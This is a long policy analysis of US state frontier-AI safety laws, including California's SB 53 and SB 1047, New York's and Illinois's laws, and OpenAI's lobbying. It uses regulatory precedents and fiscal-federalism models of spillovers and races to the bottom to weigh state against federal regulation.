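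This route covers only incident reports. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) said that if federal standards matched or exceeded California's protections, further action would be necessary to keep companies from facing "duplicative or conflicting requirements". SB 53 also requires a state department to recommend updates to the statutory definitions every year and to align them with any federal definition that suits the law's purposes.

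Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) points out that New York and Illinois have similar provisions. They differ in ways that could matter:

- New York's route also covers only incident reports, and developers that use it must send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time.
- Illinois lets a federal standard satisfy duties across its whole act, but only if the federal rules also require independent audits equivalent to its own.

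If Congress required developers to report incidents within ten days, California could accept that in place of its 15-day rule, but New York and Illinois would probably not consider it equivalent to their 72-hour rules. A federal deadline of 72 hours, with the same rule for emergencies, could work for California and New York, but not for Illinois unless it came with an audit requirement. The states have therefore allowed one federal rule to replace several state duties, but Congress would have to match the strictest state to replace them all.

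### OpenAI's request to Newsom

Seven weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI asked him for a much broader arrangement. Lehane (2025), the company's chief of global affairs, made the request in a letter of 11 August 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. He asked California to avoid "duplication and inconsistencies" with the rules of similar democracies, and proposed that the state treat a frontier developer as compliant once it had signed the EU code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. OpenAI had announced that it would sign the code and had agreed to let CAISI evaluate its models' national security capabilities.

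The request addressed a real problem. When a company has already written a safety framework for European regulators, neither the company nor the public gains much from a second one written for California. Lehane also argued that federal agencies could run some tests that states could not, because those tests require access to sensitive information.

But a company can sign an agreement without following it, and the agreements cover different things. A promise to let federal experts test a model does not protect employees who report dangers or require the company to publish its safety framework. The European code is closer to SB 53, but its reporting deadlines, as CSIS lists them, are stricter in some cases and looser in others: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harms. California requires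 companies to report an imminent risk of death within 24 hours, so accepting the code as a complete substitute could have delayed the most urgent warnings.

California granted a small part of the request. SB 53 recognizes federal but not European standards, and only for incident reports, and developers have to meet the standard, not just sign up to it. OpenAI has since moved closer to the states. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company proposed in June 2026 that Congress write the approach of the California, New York and Illinois measures into federal law and then override the states. That plan would be hard to carry out if the three laws contradicted one another.

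### Three frontier laws and more than a thousand AI bills

Critics often support the patchwork objection with much larger numbers. R Street's *AI Policy Contagion* counts more than 1,500 state bills with some connection to AI. Built In's *State AI Regulations*, citing the National Conference of State Legislatures, reports that 38 states adopted more than 100 AI laws in the first half of 2025. President Trump warned of 50 different regulatory regimes in his order against state AI laws, according to the UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*.

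Very few of these measures concern catastrophic risk from frontier models. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) found that companion chatbots were the most active area of state AI regulation that year, with more than 100 bills. Fourteen states enacted laws on companion chatbots or something similar in the first half of the year. Three states have a comprehensive frontier safety law.

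The larger numbers still matter to a company like OpenAI, which trains frontier models and also runs a chatbot. It may have to follow dozens of state laws on children's safety, mental health and fake images, and those laws may well be inconsistent. The evidence of inconsistency is also mixed. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* examined state AI laws from 2023 to 2025 and found a growing consensus rather than contradictions. Repealing SB 53 would not remove any chatbot laws. A count of all AI bills can support a general federal statute, but it is weak evidence against a state law on frontier safety.

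R Street objects that bad ideas are "contagious" and spread from state to state. This differs from the objection to a patchwork of state laws, because if all fifty states copied the same bad rule, companies would have a uniform national rule and still have good reason to object to it.

### Where the laws could drift apart

Critics have continued to raise the objection even as the state laws have converged. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, an October post for the libertarian Cato Institute, called a regulatory patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" and cited the country's experience with other digital technologies. Two months later, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warned of "varying definitions, obligations, and enforcement standards" in a report that covered chatbots and digital replicas as well as frontier models, as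 reported by Jones (2026) in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*. For the frontier laws alone, the complaint about definitions is mostly wrong, but the one about obligations is partly right because Illinois requires audits.

Enforcement is harder to judge because New York's law and most of Illinois's have not yet taken effect. Three attorneys general will interpret nearly identical wording, and they may disagree about when a statement is misleading or an incident report is late. The laws may also change. New York's new office can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, and California could raise its computing threshold while Illinois keeps the old one. Such changes would make some states' laws stricter than others long before they made the laws contradict each other.

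Some duplicate costs would also grow with each state that passed a law. New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, which California's SB 53 does not. As a hypothetical example, if a state's oversight office cost $5 million a year and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $1 million. With fifty such offices, each developer would pay $50 million a year, not counting the cost of complying with the laws. Fifty identical laws could therefore be expensive even if a company never had to change its conduct from one state to another.

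States could reduce this duplication by sharing the work. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. New York is well placed to start, because its law puts the oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services and lets that office send incident reports to other government bodies at its discretion. Developers would still have to file in each state that requires a report until those states agreed to accept a single filing.

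## How California's rules become national rules

A California law can change what companies do nationwide even if no other state copies it. The political scientist David Vogel named this the "California effect" in his 1995 book *Trading Up*, using the state's limits on car exhaust as his model. According to *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, an essay introducing research that grew out of the book, Vogel argued that trade could pull rules toward the strictest standard as well as toward the weakest. Many people had expected a race to the bottom, in which governments weaken their rules to compete for business.

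The effect depends on what it costs to serve California separately. Suppose a carmaker sells a million cars a year in the United States, 120,000 of them in California, and California starts to require a filter that costs $200. Filters for the California cars would cost $24 million a year, and filters for every car would cost $200 million. The carmaker will fit them everywhere only if the extra cost of making two versions is more than the $176 million difference. If the filter costs $20, that threshold falls to $17.6 million.

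Once companies have paid to meet a strict rule, they may lobby other governments to impose it on their competitors. The "California effect" can therefore mean either that companies follow California's rule in states that never adopted it or that other states adopt the rule themselves. Only the second requires a vote by the other state's legislators, though people often conflate the two.

### When one market's rules spread

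Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, studied the same process in European Union law and called it the "Brussels effect". Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, set out five conditions for a government's rules to spread through the market alone:

- a market too valuable for companies to abandon;
- officials with the expertise and powers to enforce the rules;
- a political preference for strict rules;
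- a target that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, unlike investment capital;
- products or conduct that companies cannot cheaply divide between markets.

Companies may be unable to follow different rules in different markets for legal, technical or economic reasons. When the EU blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the two American companies could not merge in the United States alone, although American officials had cleared the deal. Google changed its data practices worldwide because it had trouble separating European data from the rest. Dow Chemical could have made different products for different markets but found it cheaper to make everything to the European standard. Labor rules, by contrast, are easy to follow separately in each market, because a company can give its workers in France longer vacations than its workers in Texas.

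Bradford counts cars among the products that companies can make in different versions for different markets, since carmakers use different technology where emission standards differ. They did this within the United States too, and for years sold one version of some models in California and another in the other 49 states. California's car emission standards, Vogel's best-known example, are therefore a doubtful case of companies adopting a rule everywhere. The standards spread more because other governments copied them.

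### Vehicle emissions

California wrote the country's first vehicle emission rules in the 1960s, after a 1959 law told state health officials to set standards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025). In 1967 Congress barred the states from setting standards for new vehicles but made an exception for California. The state can ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver, which the agency must grant unless one of a few grounds for refusal applies. No other state can qualify, because the law limits waivers to states that had their own standards before 30 March 1966, as the Government Accountability Office explained in a letter printed in the Congressional Record (2025).

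Congress made the exception because California's conditions were unusually severe, and some members also wanted the state to serve as a laboratory for pollution controls. The state seems to have worked as one. EPOnline's *Government Study Finds California's Emissions Standards Scientifically Sound* (2006) reported that a National Research Council committee found that California's standards tended to spur better technology that benefited the rest of the country.

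Congress later let other states adopt California's standards but not write their own. By 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of them. California estimated that it and these states accounted for more than 40% of the country's new light-vehicle registrations in 2023. California alone accounts for about 12% of vehicle sales, according to the World Economic Forum's *Four major car companies have joined California in tightening emissions* (2019). Adoption by other states therefore more than tripled the market that California's rules covered.

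Some carmakers adopted California's requirements nationwide. Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen reached an outline agreement with the state in 2019, while the first Trump administration was preparing to loosen the federal standards. Volvo joined them the next year, but other large carmakers did not sign. IVN reported that the agreement gave the companies an extra year and more flexibility to meet the state's greenhouse gas targets, instead of the stricter rules they might have faced if California won in court. The companies wanted one set of rules, which fits Vogel's account, but they also negotiated easier terms.

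In 2025 Congress used the Congressional Review Act against the waivers. The act lets the Senate undo a recent agency rule by a simple majority, while most bills need 60 of its 100 votes. Three resolutions disapproved waivers for California's phase-out of new gasoline cars by 2035, its requirement that manufacturers sell more zero-emission trucks, and its limits on nitrogen oxides from heavy vehicles. Congress's audit office and the Senate's parliamentarian had both concluded that a waiver was not a "rule" under the act. Congress passed the resolutions anyway, and President Trump signed them on 12 June.

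California and ten other states sued the same day. They argue that Congress could not use the shortcut because a waiver is an order on one applicant's request. At a hearing in February 2026, the judge said some of their claims faced "a significant challenge", according to Law360's *State of California et al v. United States of America et al*. The case was still pending in November.

The administration tried the method again in June 2026, when the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, one of them from 2009 (Aber, Freedhoff and colleagues, 2026, *EPA Sends 4 More California Vehicle Emission Waivers to Congress*). In July, it added two on ships and harbor craft. The EPA argued that the four waivers were rules because they had "prospective, national effects". On 2 September, Beryl Howell, a federal judge in Washington, ordered the agency to withdraw or correct its reclassifications, according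 to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration’s Attack* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

The administration appealed, and senior Republican senators asked the appeals court on 4 November to overturn the ruling. Shepardson (2026) reported in *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling* that the Senate had by then effectively run out of time to vote on the four waivers. The Justice Department is also suing to stop one of California's older car programs, arguing that a federal energy law preempts it.

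### Data-breach notices

In 2002 California passed the first state law requiring companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. The law took effect in 2003 and applied to any company that did business in California and held unencrypted data such as a resident's name and Social Security number. Companies had to notify only California residents.

California's breach notification law became nationally important in 2005, when ChoicePoint, a data broker based in Georgia, admitted that it had sold personal records to identity thieves. It first wrote to about 35,000 Californians, as the law required. Officials in other states asked why their residents had not been notified, and ChoicePoint then notified about 110,000 more people around the country. Notifying only Californians would have been easy and cheap, so the cost of treating states differently had little to do with the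 decision. ChoicePoint notified the others because leaving them out was embarrassing.

Other states soon copied California's data breach notification law, and by 2018 all fifty had one. The laws differed on deadlines, on what counted as personal data and on when a company had to tell state officials. Congress passed a notification rule for health records in 2009 and debated general bills for years without enacting one. Companies ended up with fifty different laws, much as critics of state AI laws fear, but people in every state gained a protection that Congress had not given them.

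### Consumer privacy

The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 gave residents the right to find out what data a business held on them, have it deleted and stop the business from selling it. The act took effect in 2020 and covers companies that do business in the state and exceed certain size or data-use thresholds. California did not need federal permission, and no federal privacy statute covered most of these companies.

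Microsoft announced in 2019 that it would extend the core rights in the California Consumer Privacy Act to customers throughout the United States. Many other companies offered the new choices only to Californians, since they could ask users where they lived and treat residents of different states differently. Because privacy rights are fairly easy to limit to one state, the size of California's market did not by itself make them national.

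California's privacy law also prompted other legislatures to take up privacy, though many did not adopt California's version. Virginia passed its own general privacy law in 2021, and by the end of 2024 at least 17 more states had done the same. Many of them followed Virginia's version, which businesses generally preferred to California's.

In 2022 a House committee voted 53 to 2 for a national privacy bill that would have displaced most state privacy laws. Anna Eshoo, who two years later asked California to leave frontier AI to Congress, cast one of the two votes against it. The bill never reached the House floor, partly because Californians objected to losing their own privacy law.

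### Net neutrality

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. The Federal Communications Commission repealed its national rules in December 2017 and declared that states could not write their own. California passed a law anyway in 2018, and Wiener was its author. The law barred providers from blocking or slowing lawful websites, charging websites for faster delivery, or taking payment to exempt particular services from a customer's data limit.

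The Justice Department sued within hours after California's governor signed the state's net neutrality law in 2018. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld the Federal Communications Commission's repeal of the national net neutrality rules but rejected its blanket ban on state laws, because the commission had just said it lacked the authority to regulate the subject itself. The Justice Department dropped its suit in 2021, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit refused to block California's law.

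When enforcement of California's net neutrality law began in 2021, AT&T ended a program that let companies pay to exempt their services from customers' data limits. It ended the program nationwide, saying that the internet is not divided by state borders. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of a company changing its conduct everywhere because it could not easily act differently in each state. Copying by other states mattered less, since only a handful passed net neutrality laws and Washington State acted before California.

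### The closest precedent for SB 1047

Vehicle emissions rules are the most famous precedent, but they give weak support to a state acting alone. Congress authorized California to set its own standards, required a federal agency to review each set before granting a waiver, and let other states choose between California's standards and the federal ones. SB 1047 had no such authorization. The emissions system better supports a proposal in which Congress would set a national AI standard, let one state set a stricter one, and allow other states to copy that state's standard exactly. The fight over the waivers also shows the risk of relying on federal permission. Congress used an expedited procedure against them that it could not use against an ordinary state law such as SB 53, because that law did not need a federal agency's approval.

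Wiener relied on the privacy precedent in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, which listed data privacy, social media and net neutrality as fields in which California had acted when Congress had not. The privacy act resembles SB 1047 in that California passed it without federal permission, many of the companies it regulates are in the state, and critics predicted that it would drive them away.

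The privacy precedent supports his claims that California could act alone and that technology companies would probably stay. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that SB 1047 would have governed the whole country. A company can limit data deletion rights to Californians, but to limit safe training practices to the frontier model Californians use, it would have to pay to train a second model for everyone else.

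SB 53 is more like the breach law of 2002, because both mainly require companies to disclose information they might prefer to keep private. Other states were quick to copy both, though the breach law took about 15 years to reach every state and SB 53 has so far reached two.

### Whether AI rules can stay in one state

California only partly meets Bradford's first four conditions when it comes to frontier AI. The state has a large market, but Meta withheld a model from the EU, which shows that a company will sometimes give up an even larger one. California's legislature has been willing to pass strict rules, but the governor vetoed SB 1047, and Illinois now has the strictest of the three state laws. The state's air regulators have decades of experience with engines, while SB 1047 would have relied on a new board and the attorney general. Customers cannot easily leave California to get a different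 model, but laboratories and data centers can move.

The fifth condition matters most. Siegmann and Anderljung applied Bradford's account to the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They pointed out that to make two versions of an AI product, a company may have to change a basic feature early in development and then maintain two sets of technology, which they called "early forking". Where forking is expensive, the company will often sell the compliant version everywhere. They tentatively expected this for some high-risk products, such as medical devices, and especially for duties on risk management, record-keeping, transparency and cybersecurity. They thought it might also happen with general-purpose models, because developers would want the products built on those models to meet European rules.

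Suppose a rule requires a developer to remove dangerous biological data before training, at a cost of $30 million. The developer must spend that on its California model whether or not it trains another. Training a second model without the restriction for the rest of the country would cost at least another $100 million if it only just reached SB 1047's threshold. The developer will train one model under California's rule unless selling the second model to its other customers would bring in at least $100 million more than selling them the first. The cost of the rule also does not grow with the number of users, so the filter calculation for cars, each of which needs its own filter, does not apply. The developer might follow California's rule nationwide even if the state had only 2% of its customers.

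A change made after training is often much cheaper to confine. A company can give the same base model different filters, warnings or age checks in different states. It can also turn off a hosted service, as OpenAI did in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after a dispute with the country's privacy regulator. The type of duty matters more than whether the law as a whole is about AI:

| Duty | Could a developer limit it to California? |
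|---|---|
| Change the data used to train the base model | Only by training a second model |
| Protect the model's weights from theft | No, because a thief can use a copy anywhere |
| Test the model for dangerous capabilities | Hardly, because the results apply to the same model everywhere |
| Publish a safety framework | No, because anyone can read it |
| Add warnings or filters to a hosted model | Usually, by using the customer's location |
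| Withhold a hosted model | Usually, if the law restricts only its offer in California |
| Withhold downloadable weights | Not once anyone has published them |

Some duties that a developer cannot confine to California are relatively light. A safety framework that a company publishes for California is also available to readers in Ohio at no extra cost, and the company does not have to treat its Ohio customers differently. Bradford's theory predicts that such duties will spread easily, but opponents should worry less about them than about a training rule that changes what the model can do.

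SB 1047's ban on releasing a dangerous model did not fit Bradford's theory neatly. Under her theory, a company obeys a strict rule in one market and then chooses to follow it elsewhere. The bill would have removed that choice because it did not limit the ban to releases in California. A San Francisco lab could not lawfully have sold a banned model in Ohio, even if it kept the model from Californians. California could have banned only the offer of a dangerous model in the state, though that would have protected Californians less.

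### The democratic objection

If California's rules govern a model that the whole country uses, people in the other 49 states live under decisions by legislators they cannot vote out. In August 2025, as California considered nearly 50 AI bills, the R Street Institute, a think tank, warned in *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy* that "the preferences of one state legislature" would decide the nation's AI future. It asked Congress to step in.

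In Reason's *California's Tech Regulations Could Strangle AI Innovation for the Whole Country*, Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, disputed the argument, often made by defenders of state power, that states are laboratories where one can try a policy without risk to the others. "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment," he said. His example was a rule on automated decisions from California's privacy agency, which he said forced national companies to redesign their products. In the same article, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute predicted that any comprehensive AI law in California would probably become the de facto national standard, because the state has a large market and many AI companies.

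Chilson is right that a policy which changes products everywhere is a poor experiment. If every lab follows California's rule nationwide, nobody can compare states with the rule to states without it. But this objection applies less to most of SB 53's duties, which add information that other states can still decide for themselves how to use.

R Street writes that California's approach "can quickly spread to other states" because of the state's size, but this combines two complaints. One is that other states copy California's law. In that case, the people affected elected the legislators responsible. New Yorkers can vote out the politicians who passed the RAISE Act, and Illinois voters can do the same in their state. The other complaint is that companies apply California's rule in states that never adopted it. The objection that people didn't elect the legislators who made the rule applies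 only in this second case.

Supporters of state regulation can answer that companies choose to sell in California and then, for their own convenience, choose to treat customers in other states the same way, which California does not force them to do. Americans already accept something similar in corporate law, where investors throughout the country depend on Delaware's rules because so many companies incorporate there.

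This answer works well for a company that could realistically do otherwise, such as one that offers privacy rights to everyone when it could limit them to Californians. It works less well for a training rule. Bradford describes European rules as creating "involuntary incentives", because companies would often prefer a different standard but cannot afford to lose the market. By contrast, a company can incorporate outside Delaware without losing its customers there. Even if a company chooses freely to follow California's rule nationwide, its customers in Ohio have not made that choice. The answer is weakest for SB 1047's release ban, which would have applied directly to a San Francisco lab's sales in Ohio.

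Bradford also notes that companies serving several strict markets may follow a combination of rules harsher than any one government required. A developer might adopt a single global policy that meets New York's reporting deadline, Illinois's audit requirement and Europe's rules on manipulation, even though no legislature would have voted for that policy as a whole.

Supporters' stronger reply is that Congress can override California's rules on frontier AI. Ohio's voters help elect Congress, which can replace those rules with national ones or remove them. Congress sometimes uses this power when enough members object, as it did in the emissions resolutions, even against a program it had supported for more than 50 years.

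Congress's failure to override SB 53 does not prove that voters outside California consent to it. An override bill would usually need 60 votes in the Senate, so a minority of senators could preserve a California law that most of the country disliked. The 60-vote requirement can also block a national safety law that most of the country wants. People outside California may then get some of the protection they want only because California acted.

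The strength of the objection depends on what California requires. A rule that forced every American model to refuse certain political topics would let one state's legislators shape what the whole country could read. Requiring a lab to guard its weights against theft would impose costs on customers elsewhere but leave them the same product. California could meet much of the objection by applying duties only within its own market where possible, and limiting the rest to disclosure, security and testing. SB 53 comes fairly close to that, though it does not limit its duties to models offered in the state. SB 1047 was further from it because its release ban could have prevented people in other states from getting a model at all.

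## Spillovers between states and the choice of who should regulate

California's legislators answer only to Californians, but their AI rules can bring costs and benefits to people in every state. Economists call these effects spillovers and study them as part of fiscal federalism, the branch of economics concerned with which level of government should do what. Most of this work concerns taxes and public spending, but the reasoning also applies to safety rules, because governments also provide protection from disaster. *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) includes disaster policy and infectious disease control among the tasks for which people still debate the proper level of government.

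### Oates's decentralization theorem

The field's best-known result is the decentralization theorem, which the economist Wallace Oates published in 1972. It concerns public goods that a government provides to everyone in an area, such as parks. If each local government chooses the efficient level for its own residents, the result is at least as good as any single level that a central government could set for all of them. For example, if one town wants ten acres of park and its neighbor wants two, their town councils can satisfy both, but a national ministry that gives every town the same acreage must disappoint at least one.

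The theorem depends on three assumptions:

- There are no spillovers, so each town's parks serve only its own residents.
- There are no savings from central provision, so an acre of park costs the same whoever provides it.
- The central government sets one uniform level everywhere.

The economics paper *Optimal fiscal federalism* describes Oates's approach as a balance between the waste that arises when central provision fails to reflect differences between places and the waste that arises when local provision leaves out effects across the border. For example, if people from the next town also use a park, a council that counts only its own residents will make the park too small. Oates's remedy was a matching grant, in which the central government pays part of the cost, and more where the spillover is larger.

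Frontier AI violates the first assumption. If a lab in San Francisco stops its model from helping someone make a pathogen, people in all fifty states are safer.

One argument for federal regulation is that it saves states from duplicating scientific work. Richard Revesz generally favored leaving environmental rules to the states, but in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* (1997) he saw little reason for each state to repeat the same scientific assessment of a pollutant. Likewise, one competent test of a model for dangerous capabilities could serve every state. Revesz thought the savings were much smaller when governments set standards. Peter Swire, another law professor, noted in 1996 that the argument for sharing this work had weakened because many states had built large environmental agencies. No state has a comparable AI agency, so the argument is stronger for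 AI.

The third assumption is usually realistic, since a federal agency would need enormous amounts of information to fit its rules to each state. But in Oates's theorem, local governments do better because they can give different people different things. State rules on frontier AI often lack that advantage, because a developer trains one model for everyone.

Agrawal and colleagues also describe a model by the economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate that weighs spillovers against the gains from fitting policy to local preferences. Local provision is better when spillovers are weak, and central provision is better when they are strong. Frontier safety has strong spillovers and offers little room for local variety, so this reasoning favors federal regulation, as long as the federal government takes the spillovers into account and provides the protection.

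### When a state's interest differs from the country's

A simple model shows which mistakes a state is likely to make. Suppose a safety rule has a benefit B and a cost C for the whole country, and one state's residents receive a share b of the benefit and bear a share c of the cost.

- The country gains from the rule if B > C.
- The state gains from it if bB > cC, which is the same as B/C > c/b.

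If a state's share of a rule's cost equals its share of the benefit, its interest matches the country's. Otherwise the state will reject some rules that would benefit the country on balance, or adopt some that would harm it. The table gives an example of each. The numbers are invented, except for California's share of the population, which is about 12%.

| | California | A state of equal population with few developers |
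|---|---|---|
| Share of national benefit (b) | 12% | 12% |
| Share of national cost (c) | 50% | 5% |
| National benefit and cost (B and C) | 100 and 40 | 50 and 100 |
| State's own benefit and cost | 12 and 20 | 6 and 5 |
| State's decision | Declines the rule | Adopts the rule |
| Effect on the country | Misses a net gain of 60 | Suffers a net loss of 50 |

With these shares, California would adopt a rule only if the national benefit were more than about 4.2 times the national cost. The other state would adopt a rule even if the national benefit were only 42% of the national cost. A concentrated industry therefore biases its home state toward too little regulation, while states with few developers may regulate too much.

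On this model, California is the state least likely to overregulate AI developers, because so much of the cost falls on its own residents. This weakens the fear among SB 1047's opponents that California would burden the rest of the country. If California adopts a strict rule anyway, that is some evidence that the rule is worth having. The same rule deserves more suspicion when it comes from a state without developers. For example, Illinois, which has none of the large labs, added the annual audit that California's legislature had dropped from SB 53, though this does not show that the audit is a bad idea.

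The result depends heavily on the 50% figure. The labs' staff and offices are largely in California, and so is much of the tax revenue they produce, but their shareholders and customers live all over the country. If a rule delays a new model, users everywhere wait for it. If a rule's burden is spread in proportion to population, California bears 12% of it and has no bias. The bias is strongest for rules that threaten jobs or drive companies away.

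States could in theory correct these mistakes by paying each other. In the first example, California would lose 8 by adopting the rule, while the other states together would gain 68 (a benefit of 88 minus a cost of 20). Any payment to California between 8 and 68 would leave both sides better off. Agrawal and colleagues describe models in which neighboring governments make such payments voluntarily, without needing a central government, but regard these models as exceptions to the general view that spillovers cause waste.

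Each of the other 49 states would prefer that another state pay California. In *The Collective-Action Constitution*, a Volokh Conspiracy blog post introducing his book, Duke law professor Neil Siegel counted only about 200 agreements between states, with a median of three members. According to Revesz, states rarely bargain over air pollution because they have not agreed on who may pollute to begin with and have no accepted way to measure whose smoke lands where. They would find it even harder to agree on how much an AI safety rule reduces the risk of a pandemic.

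### Where the model can mislead

The model treats B as a known number, although for frontier safety it is mostly a guess. Suppose a rule costs 40, and half of the experts put its benefit at 300 while the other half put it at 20. The average benefit is 160, four times the cost, so the country should adopt the rule. California would still decline, because it would receive 12% of the benefit, or 19.2, and bear half of the cost, or 20. In practice the error would be harder to see, because legislators who wanted to protect local companies could cite the lower estimate and legislators elsewhere could cite the higher one. Daniel Esty, a critic whom Revesz quotes, wrote of a "natural political tendency to discount unknown and uncertain future harms". That tendency would lead to too little regulation in Washington as well as in the states.

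The model also leaves out people abroad. Congress represents more of the people at risk than a state legislature does, but the United States has only about 4% of the world's population. If Americans bore 60% of the cost of a rule that protected everyone on earth equally, the rule would serve their own interest only if its worldwide benefits were more than 15 times its costs. That is a larger bias than California's in the example above.

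Legislators may not try to maximize their state's welfare. California's legislature passed SB 1047, although the state's own companies would have borne much of the cost. Perhaps its members thought the benefits were very large, cared about people in other states or wanted credit for acting first. The eight California members of Congress who urged a veto behaved more as the model predicts. So far, 47 states have no comprehensive frontier safety law, even though few of them have developers to protect. One possible reason is that they benefit from California's law anyway. Once California requires a lab to guard its model weights, an identical law in Ohio adds little safety, and Ohio's legislators can spend their time on something else.

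Lobbying is another reason laws depart from the public interest, and some writers argue that it distorts state politics more than national politics. Revesz doubted this, arguing that a few companies with a great deal at stake can outmatch millions of people with a little at stake as easily in Washington as in Sacramento. He also noted that companies sometimes ask for regulation because it keeps out competitors, and that some regions support federal rules to gain an advantage over others. Moving AI regulation to Congress would give the rest of the country a vote but would not eliminate lobbying.

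The last problem is that the federal government may set no rule at all. Suppose states adopt ten rules, six with a national net gain of 60 each and four with a net loss of 50 each, for a total gain of 160. If Congress adopted only the six good rules, the gain would be 360, but if it passed only two of them, the gain would be 120, less than under the states. The choice between state and federal regulation therefore depends on how often Congress would act as well as on how good its rules would be.

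Letting states act while Congress keeps the power to override them could work better than leaving regulation to either alone, if Congress removed the bad rules and kept the good ones. But Congress might instead remove all of them and replace them with nothing, which in this example would reduce the gain from 160 to zero. Rubenstein's *Federalism & Algorithms* recounts that in 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation with no federal rules to replace it. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The House's approach was unusual, since the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress does not typically displace state law without replacing it with a federal rule.

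### Races to the bottom

States also react to each other's rules, and a race to the bottom can leave all of them with weaker protection than they wanted. The fear that AI developers would leave California could start such a race. California might drop a useful rule because Texas has not adopted it, and Texas might decline to adopt it to attract the labs.

In the article, Revesz summarizes his case against treating this danger as a general reason for federal regulation. He argues that a state competing for companies is selling the right to locate there, and that competition among sellers is usually good. He relies on a 1988 model by Oates and Robert Schwab, in which many states compete for investment by choosing a tax rate and an environmental standard. More investment raises wages, but to attract it a state must give up tax revenue or clean air. In the model, each state taxes companies just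 enough to pay for the services they use, and tightens its standard until residents value a little more clean air exactly as much as the wages they would lose. This outcome is best for the country as well as for each state.

The model assumes conditions that frontier AI does not meet. It deals with harm that stays in the state that permits it, while a dangerous AI model can harm people anywhere. It also assumes that no state or company is large enough to influence the terms. Revesz acknowledges that a powerful company can obtain rules that are too weak, and that a powerful state can impose rules that are too strict. California has a few very large developers that can threaten to leave, but other states would struggle to match its workforce, which makes the threat less believable. Theory alone cannot predict whether the developers' size or the state's workforce matters more.

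Revesz argues that the federal government should set a floor if competition between states makes rules too weak, and a ceiling if it makes them too strict. A floor is therefore the remedy for California's error in the first example above, and a ceiling is the remedy for the other state's. He also doubts that a federal rule on one subject would end the competition, because states could still compete by weakening other rules or cutting taxes.

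Empirical studies have found some support for a race to the bottom. Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, examined whether states' enforcement of federal pollution laws from 1985 to 2000 responded to enforcement in the states they competed with for investment. States might also follow each other toward stricter enforcement, so the sign of such a race is a lopsided response, in which a state relaxes enforcement when its competitors are laxer but does not tighten it when they are stricter. Konisky and Woods, in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, found this pattern in 35 years of state enforcement of air pollution and surface mining rules. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom*, found that economic competition also helped spread state laws that forbid environmental agencies to set stricter standards than the federal ones.

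In the two enforcement studies, states competed over how firmly to apply existing federal standards. This supports Revesz's doubt that a federal standard ends the competition. States could compete in the same way under a federal AI law that relied on them for enforcement.

States have not so far entered a race to the bottom on frontier AI laws. New York weakened its bill to match California's, but New York had no such law before, and Illinois then went further than both. Too few states have acted to rule out a race later, especially if a state offers a lab a good reason to move.

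Spillovers between states are enough to justify federal AI rules, even without a race to the bottom. Revesz rejects the race as a general justification for federal regulation, but he calls spillovers a compelling reason for it where states cannot easily bargain. He gives the example of endangered species that live in a single state, which bears most of the cost of protecting them while people across the country value their survival. Frontier AI safety has much the same structure, since the state where the labs are located would bear most of the cost of regulating them while people across the country would benefit.

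But a federal law can fail to correct spillovers. The Clean Air Act of 1970 limited pollution in the air around a factory, and states could meet the limits by letting companies build taller smokestacks that sent the smoke into neighboring states. In 1970, two stacks in the country were higher than 500 feet, and by 1985 more than 180 were. A federal AI law that covered only public releases could similarly encourage developers to use their riskiest models internally.

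### Collective action federalism

Some legal scholars find a similar economic logic in the Constitution. In *Collective Action Federalism*, Cooter and Siegel argue that Article I, Section 8, which lists most of Congress's powers, was a response to problems the states could not solve separately. In the 1780s the states had taxed each other's trade and left others to pay for the national government. The Constitutional Convention of 1787 told the committee drafting the text that Congress should be able to legislate where the states were "separately incompetent". Cooter and Siegel read this phrase as referring to what a state cannot achieve alone, whatever its legal authority.

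Under collective action federalism, Congress has a reason to regulate when one state's choice makes it harder for other states to reach their goals. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Theory of Collective Action Federalism*, Siegel contrasts two Supreme Court cases. If one state lets people carry guns near schools, another can still enforce its own ban, so Congress has little reason to step in. If California permits medical marijuana, some of it may cross into Arizona and make Arizona's ban harder to enforce, which gives Congress a reason to regulate. Cooter and Siegel also mention contagious diseases as harms that spill over state borders. A frontier model that could help cause a pandemic easily meets this test.

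Siegel's book adds that Congress can act even if some states lose, as long as it rationally concludes that its action would help one group of states more than it would harm the other. This is close to the condition B > C. In the first invented example, Congress could impose the rule on an unwilling California because the other states would gain 68 and California would lose 8.

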